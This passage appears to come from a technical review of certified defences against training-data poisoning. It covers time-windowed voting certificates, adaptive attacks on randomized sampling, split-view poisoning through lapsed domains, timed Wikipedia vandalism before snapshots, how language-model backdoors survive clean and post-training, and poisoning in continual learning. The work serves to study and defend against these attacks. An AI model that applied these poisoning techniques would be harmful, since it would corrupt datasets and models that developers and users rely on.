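The argument holds only if the honest data is the same whatever the attacker does. Wang and Feizi define the clean training set, S, as the data the site would have collected without an attacker. If the attack also changes what honest people submit, the collected data can differ from S by more than the attacker's own samples, and a certificate for a number of samples or for a duration may no longer apply.

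The attacker must also stay within the budget whatever happens. An attack planned to continue until the label changes has no fixed duration, so a six-month certificate covers only its first six months.

The same reasoning applies to Levine and Feizi's partition vote and to Sosnin and colleagues' certified gradient training, because their proofs also cover every permitted dataset. It applies even if the attacker knows the random seeds, because training is deterministic once the operator has fixed them, and the vote count is valid for any seed.

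A deterministic vote therefore doesn't need Bose and colleagues' framework to protect it from feedback. The framework's main advantage is that it covers a model that carries its parameters forward forever while an attacker poisons a steady share of its data.

### When the proof depends on random draws

Computer scientists have studied the same question in detail for *streaming algorithms*, which keep a small summary of a long stream, for example to estimate how many different visitors a site has had. *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) points out that a deterministic algorithm is safe from adaptive attackers because it is correct on every possible input. The usual proof for a randomized algorithm assumes that the stream is fixed before the algorithm makes its random draws, so it no longer applies if later data can depend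 on earlier draws.

*Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (2020) notes that the data and the algorithm's internal state can become linked even without an attacker, for instance when users react to the answers they get.

Some certificates for poisoned data have the same weakness. Rose and Oprea's method trains many models on random subsets. If an attacker replaces one of the 2,700 headlines in a window, a random subset of 54 has a 2% chance of including the poisoned one. But if the site chooses a subset's positions in the stream at the start of the month and the list leaks, the attacker can time the headline to land on one of them. The probability for that subset then rises to 100%, which is 50 times what the certificate assumes.

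The attacker doesn't need to know future draws to do damage. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, describe an attack on an algorithm that keeps each arriving number with a fixed probability, deciding only after the number has arrived. It works like this:

1. The attacker starts with the range from 0 to 1 and sends its midpoint, 0.5.
2. If the algorithm keeps the number, the attacker continues with the upper half of the range. Otherwise, the attacker continues with the lower half.
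3. The attacker sends the midpoint of the new range, and repeats.

Each new number is larger than everything the algorithm has kept and smaller than everything it has discarded. At the end, the sample is exactly the smallest numbers in the stream. A random sample of the same size from a fixed stream would probably have about the right median.

The attack needs extreme precision, since every step halves the range. For a stream of 2,700 numbers, the attacker would have to send numbers with 2,700 binary digits. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that when the number of possible values is more realistic, a larger sample is enough to restore the guarantee. Suppose the sample should reflect the share of the stream in each of M groups to within a margin m, with a probability of failure of at most f. It is enough to keep a uniformly random sample of

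2[ln M + ln(2/f)] / m²

items. For all intervals among a million possible values, M is about 5 × 10¹¹. With m = 0.1 and f = 1%, the formula gives about 6,450 items, however the attacker adapts. For a fixed stream, the VC dimension, which is 2 for intervals, would take the place of ln M, which is about 27. The protection is affordable for a large stream, but 6,450 headlines is more than twice what the news site receives in a month.

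### Hiding the draws, or making new ones

A defender can also limit what the attacker learns about past draws. One method from Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues makes failure on any single stream so unlikely that it remains unlikely across all the streams the attacker could produce. Suppose an attacker sees ten yes-or-no answers. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of answers, so any fixed strategy leads to at most 1,024 different streams. If the algorithm fails on each with probability at most 0.001%, it fails against this attacker with probability at most about 1%.

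This works only if the attacker sees few answers or the answers rarely change. With 41 possible labels per headline, 100 headlines have about 10¹⁶¹ possible label sequences. A second method runs several independent copies of the algorithm and switches to a new copy whenever the published answer has to change noticeably, so the attacker learns little about the random draws still in use. *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* and later work instead use differential privacy to limit what the published answers reveal about the algorithm's random draws.

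According to the 2026 monograph *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, some robust streaming algorithms need almost no more memory than ordinary ones to reach the same accuracy. But they estimate statistics, such as the number of distinct items, and nobody seems to have turned them into certificates for retrained classifiers.

Hiding the random draws fails if the attacker can see inside the system, for example because the operator publishes the model's weights. *The White-Box Adversarial Data Stream Model* (2022) studies an attacker who sees the algorithm's entire internal state and all its past random draws before choosing each new item, but can't see the next draw, which the algorithm makes after the item arrives. Many algorithms that are safe when the attacker sees only their answers fail in this setting.

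Bose and colleagues' certificate holds against an attacker who watches the model and adapts, because the attacker has to prepare a poisoned point before the random draw that decides whether it gets through, and before any noise is added to the update. Kumar and colleagues' certificate for windows of inputs does not cover an attacker who can see the noise.

A news site that trains on random subsets can protect its certificate by drawing new subsets for every window, after that window's data are complete. Even if the attacker used every earlier draw to choose the data, the data are fixed before the new draw, so the ordinary proof applies. This takes more computing time than temporal aggregation, because the site must train every model again for each window instead of keeping last month's models and replacing a few.

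## When does a window fail to contain poisoned data?

A six-month window excludes data from an attack that ended seven months ago only if the site knows how old its data are and carries nothing over from earlier models. Both conditions often fail. Several common practices invalidate certificates for duration (how long an attack lasted) but not certificates for earliness (how long ago it began).

### What the dates have to guarantee

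Wang and Feizi assume that an attacker cannot directly set the birth dates of samples. If an attack starts in period t₀ and ends in period t₁, every sample that the attacker inserts or removes must carry a date from t₀ to t₁.

The attacker can still choose when to post, or block an honest headline in March and resubmit it in May. Removals also count toward an attack's duration, so blocking and resubmitting that headline is a three-month attack, which a two-month certificate does not cover.

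The assumption rules out backdating. Suppose a news site uses 24 voters with one-month windows, and someone who starts in December 2016 can give planted headlines any date in 2015 or 2016. If the site rebuilds all 24 voters from its archive each month, the planted headlines reach every voter, and a certified earliness of 12 months guarantees nothing. If the site instead trains each voter at the end of its month and keeps it, which also saves computing time, the backdated headlines arrive too late to affect the 23 older voters.

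### Old addresses with new content

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage anyone from publishing the images themselves. Each user downloads the images from those addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that an attacker can buy a domain whose registration has lapsed and put new images at the listed addresses. They call this *split-view poisoning*, because the person who compiled the list and the person who downloads from it see different content.

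At 2023 prices, $60 was enough to control about 40,000 images, or 0.01%, of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. That is far more than an attacker needs. In a local simulation, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images and left the captions unchanged. The trained model then misclassified a chosen image as the attacker wanted in 60% of cases. The researchers also bought some lapsed domains, logged the requests, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had used the attack.

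Split-view poisoning violates Wang and Feizi's assumption. An entry added to the list in 2021 keeps that date even if an attacker chose the image in 2022. Anyone who downloads the list in 2022 and sorts it by date will put the new poison into the oldest training sets, the ones a temporal vote relies on.

Carlini and colleagues propose using a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of each image that changes if the image changes at all. The compiler publishes the hashes with the list, and users discard any image that does not match. Six of the datasets they studied have since added hashes. However, honest websites also resize and re-encode their images, so the check discards harmless images too. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million,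 more than half of the original dataset.

Hashes also leave a gap in a time-based guarantee. Someone who buys a domain in 2022 can't replace its 2021 images undetected but can still remove them from the dataset, because users will discard any image that fails the hash check. Wang and Feizi count removals as poisoning, so this is still an attack on 2021 data by someone who started in 2022. Deleting samples is usually a weaker attack than inserting them, and a defender could cover it with a separate budget for the number of deleted samples. Closing the gap completely requires a stored copy of the original data or a voter trained on it at the time.

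### Edits made just before a snapshot

In Carlini and colleagues' other attack, the poisoned data has accurate dates. Developers who train on Wikipedia use periodic snapshots instead of the live site. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is live when the snapshot is taken stays in it permanently. English Wikipedia starts its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each one copies the articles in a predictable order over nearly a day, so an attacker can usually predict to within about half an hour when a given page will be copied. About 32% of the edits that volunteers eventually undo survive for more than an hour.

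From these figures, Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in one snapshot. The estimate does not account for bans or limits on the rate of editing, which would lower it considerably. Most of the other language editions they examined were easier targets.

In Wang and Feizi's terms, this attack has a duration of one period, however many articles it hits. A certificate for a duration of one month covers it, provided that the date is when that version of the article was written. If the site dates an article by its creation in 2005, an edit made this morning looks 20 years old, and the assumption fails again. An attacker who poisons every snapshot also exceeds any limit on duration.

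Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. By Carlini and colleagues' figures, lengthening the delay from five minutes to a day raises the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Taking the snapshot over 24 hours, with articles in random order, would protect about as many articles, because vandalism takes 2.5 hours to detect on average. Neither measure helps much with articles that nobody watches or with edits that look valid to a human reader.

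### Dating by first sight

Wang and Feizi suggest that an operator who collects data continuously can date each sample by when the collector first saw it. The collector cannot see a sample before it exists, so nothing an attacker plants can carry a date from before the attack, which is the only guarantee an earliness certificate requires.

Dating pages by when the crawler finds them is not enough to limit an attack's duration. Suppose an attacker posts 300 pages in March and then stops, and the crawler finds them one by one until August. Their crawl dates span six months, though the attacker was active for only one. A certificate that covers attacks lasting up to three months would not cover this one. The operator can rely on such a certificate only if they can be sure that the crawler finds new pages promptly.

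First-sight dating also takes time. An operator who buys a five-year archive in January 2017 first sees all of it that month, so the archive can't supply any older voters. For a complete vote with 24 voters and six-month windows, the operator has to collect data for 29 months. Using the archive's own dates would be quicker, but the guarantee would then depend on whoever kept the archive.

### Starting from last month's model

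Suppose the dates are right, but each monthly voter starts from the previous voter's weights instead of fresh ones. Developers do this to save computing time, and the model may also need less new data. But each voter then depends on its own data and the data of every voter before it.

An attack of earliness τ cannot affect voters that finished training before it began, so the recount for earliness still works. The certificate for duration no longer holds, because the effects of a one-month attack three years ago can carry through every later set of weights and may have influenced all 24 voters. Wang and Feizi do not discuss this case, but both conclusions follow from their proofs. The earliness certificate requires only that no voter has learned from data *later* than its own date, while the duration certificate also requires that no voter has learned from data *earlier* than its window.

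Poison can also influence later models through their settings. If the site chose its window length and number of voters by testing them on data from 2014, poison in that data may have affected the choice, and through it every model since. This influence is limited, because the poison can only affect which of the options the site considered was chosen. If the site compared 20 combinations, it could compute the vote under all 20. A headline that gets the same label and a certificate under every combination is safe whichever one the poison led the site to choose.

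### The features under the benchmark

The voters in Wang and Feizi's simulation are trained from scratch each month, but they all use features from RoBERTa, which stays fixed. RoBERTa's developers released it in 2019 and trained it partly on 63 million English news articles crawled between September 2016 and February 2019. The headlines in the benchmark run from 2012 to 2017. The simulated site of January 2017 therefore labels headlines using features learned partly from later text, and RoBERTa's training data may even include some of the stories it helps classify.

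This probably inflates the clean accuracy a little, although RoBERTa never saw the category labels as such. More importantly, the certificates hold for any change to the dated headlines that train the final layers, with RoBERTa's features held fixed, but they don't cover text an attacker planted in RoBERTa's own training data. Such text would affect all 24 voters at once, so voting wouldn't protect against it.

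An operator can avoid part of this problem by using an old feature extractor. If its training data ended in February 2019, someone who began planting text in 2026 cannot have affected it, so a certificate for an earliness of 12 months also covers the features. In the benchmark, the extractor is newer than the data, so this argument doesn't apply. The certificate for duration doesn't cover the features whichever extractor the operator uses, because a short attack could have happened while someone was collecting the extractor's training data.

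### How long poison lasts in language models

An inherited flaw would matter less if later clean training reliably removed it. Souly and colleagues tested this with their backdoor that makes a language model switch from English to German. They trained the model until the trigger worked almost every time, then continued on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training.

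One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues decline to draw a general rule from only three mixtures. An operator therefore can't tell from the number of clean steps how much of an old backdoor is left.

They did not test whether backdoors survive *post-training*, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) builds on earlier experiments in which backdoors often survived it. A backdoor that made the model produce gibberish survived when just 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned. More recently, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* found that backdoors from pretraining survived entirely clean post-training in small models, and that they survived more strongly as model size increased.

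### One model that never starts again

Hu and Duan provide the most general theory of carried-over state under attack. In their setting, datasets D₁, D₂, … arrive one at a time, and the learner cannot go back to old ones. Write θₜ for the parameters after dataset t. The learner picks the θ that minimizes

(average loss on Dₜ) + ½ ‖θ − θₜ₋₁‖², with the distance weighted by a matrix Hₜ.

The matrix Hₜ determines how strongly the penalty resists changes to the parameters in each direction. If Hₜ is zero, the model fits the newest dataset regardless of its past, and if Hₜ is infinite, the model never changes.

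Hu and Duan sort attacks by three properties. An attack is *frequent* if the number of poisoned datasets grows in proportion to the total, T, and *infrequent* if that number stays fixed. It is *unbounded* if the mean square of the poison in each dataset grows at least as fast as T. It is *shifted* if the poison moves the data in a consistent direction, and *non-shifted* if the poison averages out to zero.

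| How often | Size | Direction | Does the error go to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | Not in general |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | Not in general |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Yes, with a test that rejects suspicious updates |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Yes, and faster with a tailored penalty |

The proof of the negative results uses a very simple example. Each dataset is a single number, equal to the right answer θ* plus noise, and the attacker adds the same amount Δ to every one. The update becomes a weighted average of the old estimate, with weight cₜ, and the new number, with weight 1 − cₜ. After T datasets the expected error is

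Δ + c₁c₂…c_T × (initial error − Δ).

For any choice of penalties, either the product of the weights shrinks to zero and the error tends to Δ, or the product doesn't shrink to zero and some of the initial error remains forever, even without an attack.

Averaging T numbers divides the variance of their noise by T at best, so non-shifted poison causes an error that never disappears if the variance of the attacker's noise grows as fast as T.

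In the example of a shifted attack, the poisoned stream looks exactly like an honest stream whose right answer is θ* + Δ. No learner could tell them apart, so a window or a vote would fail too. However, the lasting error is only Δ, which may be small, and the attacker in the proof poisons *every* dataset, although the definition of a frequent attack also includes someone who poisons one in ten.

A defender who can compare datasets would do much better against that smaller attacker than the example suggests. If a tenth of the numbers are poisoned and the noise in the rest is normally distributed, then however large Δ is, the median of a long stream moves by at most about 0.14 standard deviations, though the error doesn't reach zero. But a learner that keeps only its latest parameters has no old numbers to take a median of.

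### Rejecting rare attacks, resisting constant noise

Hu and Duan's test for infrequent attacks scores the last two updates together. In their experiments, it raised an alarm when the score exceeded 2.5 times the average of the previous five. Because the test cannot identify which of the two latest datasets is poisoned, the learner returns to its parameters from before both. A false alarm can therefore undo what the learner gained from two clean datasets.

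With m poisoned datasets among T, the remaining error is provably of order m²/T. By this bound, three poisoned datasets leave nine times as much error as one, and diluting it to the same level takes nine times as many datasets in total. A model retrained on a window of w periods would no longer be trained on the poisoned datasets after w periods.

The theorem applies to linear models whose labels the attacker can change. It assumes that the right answer is the same in every dataset, which excludes drift, the reason for using a window. In Hu and Duan's formula, the score also rises when the right answer changes between neighbouring datasets, so the test may discard the first evidence of a real change.

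Rejecting datasets does not help when nearly all of them contain poison, so for frequent, bounded, non-shifted noise, Hu and Duan adjust the penalty instead. The worst-case attacker puts all the noise into the directions where it moves the parameters furthest, and the defender responds by penalizing movement in those directions more heavily. Under the standard penalty, the most sensitive direction alone can determine the error the attack causes, while the adjusted penalty spreads the damage over several directions. In the special case for which Hu and Duan prove what they call faster convergence, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/T under both penalties, and the adjusted penalty improves only the constant.

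Their experiments randomly split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and those of CIFAR-100, into 100 datasets each. On CIFAR-100 they trained only a linear layer on top of a pretrained network, and on CIFAR-10 they trained a small network from scratch. They poisoned ten of the datasets. The test caught every attack in both cases. On CIFAR-100, test accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack, so accuracy alone would have been a poor way to detect the poisoning.

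The CIFAR-100 test was easy because the attacker added 10 to every feature of every image in a poisoned dataset, and random splitting made the honest datasets all look alike. A test with a drifting stream and an attacker who stays just below the alarm threshold would be much harder.

Hu and Duan also compared two established methods. EWC penalizes changes to parameters that mattered for earlier data, while iCaRL stores a few old examples and mixes them with the new ones. When attacks were rare, iCaRL was more robust because its stored examples were clean. When every dataset contained noise, iCaRL did significantly worse than the penalty-based methods. Stored examples are also state carried over between updates, so if one is poisoned, the learner trains on it again with every update.

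### Damage from a single poisoned task

*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) examines how much one poisoned dataset can harm a model that keeps training without ever restarting. The attacker sees only one dataset, knows nothing about the others or the model, and can only apply standard image corruptions such as blur, leaving the labels correct.

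In one experiment, a model learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 two at a time. The most harmful attack, *bait*, corrupted every image of one class in the third pair and left the other class alone. The model could then separate the two classes by detecting the corruption instead of learning what the objects look like. Pawlak and colleagues compared a model that trained on all classes at once with one that used *Learning without Forgetting* (LwF), a method that keeps the new model's outputs close to the old model's.

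| Final accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Earlier classes | Poisoned pair | Later classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, clean | 93.4% | 93.6% | 92.4% |
| All at once, poisoned | 93.8% | 46.2% | 92.7% |
| In sequence (LwF), clean | 62.3% | 50.2% | 63.9% |
| In sequence (LwF), poisoned | 43.8% | 41.9% | 50.2% |

When the model saw all the data together, the damage stayed within the poisoned pair of classes. When it saw the data in sequence, the damage spread to classes that the attacker never touched, including four that the model learned later from clean data. This spread depends on the method. With EWC, which was much less accurate to begin with, the same attack lowered accuracy on earlier classes but not on later ones.

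On CIFAR-100, the attack did far less harm when it corrupted 80% of the images in the targeted classes than when it corrupted all of them. An attacker who supplies only part of a dataset would therefore achieve little with it.

Pawlak and colleagues' defence saves the model's weights before each new dataset, checks whether the model's internal activity changed in a suspicious way, and rolls back if it did. They tested the check on a collection in which 8% of the datasets were poisoned. It caught 80% of the simpler attacks, which corrupt every class, with an overall accuracy of 92.3%, and 60% of the bait attacks, with an accuracy of 86.2%. A check that never raised an alarm would be 92% accurate, about the same as the first figure and better than the second. For bait attacks, the results imply that out of every 100 datasets, the check catches about five poisoned ones, misses three and rejects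 about 11 clean ones.

Retraining from scratch on a window would remove the poisoned dataset once it left the window, but the model would also forget every class that had left, which continual learning is designed to prevent. An operator who needs knowledge from data that no longer arrives can't get it from a window, and has to accept some risk that the model also retains the effects of old poisoned data.

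### Adding noise so that old poison fades

Later clean training can provably remove earlier poison, even if the model never restarts. To get this guarantee, the trainer clips the parameter vector to a length of at most ρ after each update and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each parameter.

To see why this works, compare a poisoned model with the clean model it would have been, and train both on the same clean data from now on. After clipping, they are at most 2ρ apart. The total variation between their noisy versions is then at most

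q = erf(ρ / (√2 σ)).

This means one can pair the random draws so that each clean update makes the two noisy models identical with probability at least 1 − q. Once identical, they stay identical because they receive the same data and the same noise. The chance that they still differ after n clean updates is therefore at most qⁿ, so the probability of any particular prediction differs between them by at most qⁿ.

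CRFL, a 2021 defence, used this kind of argument for backdoors in *federated learning*, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

With ρ = σ, q is 0.68, and at most 1% of the poison's effect remains after 12 clean updates. With ρ = 3σ, q is 0.997, and halving the bound takes about 256 updates. Both settings require noise much larger than the parameters. The final layer of the headline classifier has about 31,500 weights, so the noise vector has a length of about 177σ. At ρ = σ, that is 177 times the length of the parameter vector. Keeping the noise no longer than the parameters requires ρ to be at least 177σ, which puts q so close to 1 that no realistic number of updates would help.

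The calculation is pessimistic because it ignores that clean data tends to pull both models towards the same answer. For some simple learners, such as a running mean, that pull alone makes old poison fade at a known rate. For large neural networks, experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that the pull exists but is hard to predict.

### When the model's answers become training data

Poisoned data can also affect a model after leaving the window if the model's predictions influence later training data. In the benchmark, HuffPost's editors chose each headline's category, so the model's predictions had no effect on later data. On a real site, the model might suggest a category for editors to accept or correct, and their decision would become a training label for the next month.

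Suppose an attacker plants headlines in March that make a news site's April model label every story about a certain company "good news". The site uses a one-month window, so the planted headlines are gone by the time it trains the May model. But the April model labelled 100 new stories about the company, and the editors corrected only 40 of them. The May model therefore trains on 60 wrong labels and 40 right ones. If it goes with the majority, it labels all such stories "good news" again, and the error repeats every month with no further help from the attacker. If the editors had corrected 60, the error would have ended in May.

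The filtered anomaly detectors that Kloft and Laskov studied have the same problem, since each detector filters the next one's training data. Recommendation systems are another likely case, because people can only click on what the system shows them.

Wang and Feizi's definitions correctly count the wrong labels from April and May as poison, because those labels would not exist without the attacker. The attack's duration therefore grows every month, even though the attacker worked for only one, and a certificate for a short duration soon stops applying. A certificate for earliness still holds, because none of the wrong labels can be older than the attack that led to them.

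A vote among older models makes such a loop harder to start. Editors see the label chosen by the vote, so poison that changes only the newest voter doesn't affect what they see. If a headline's certificate covers the original attack, its suggested label doesn't change, and the headline doesn't pass on the attack's effect. The risk comes from headlines without a certificate, which were a large share of the total in Wang and Feizi's tests.

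A site can break the loop by having editors label a random sample of headlines without seeing the model's suggestions, and training only on that sample. If they label a fifth of the 2,700 headlines that arrive each month, every one-month voter trains on 540 examples instead of 2,700.
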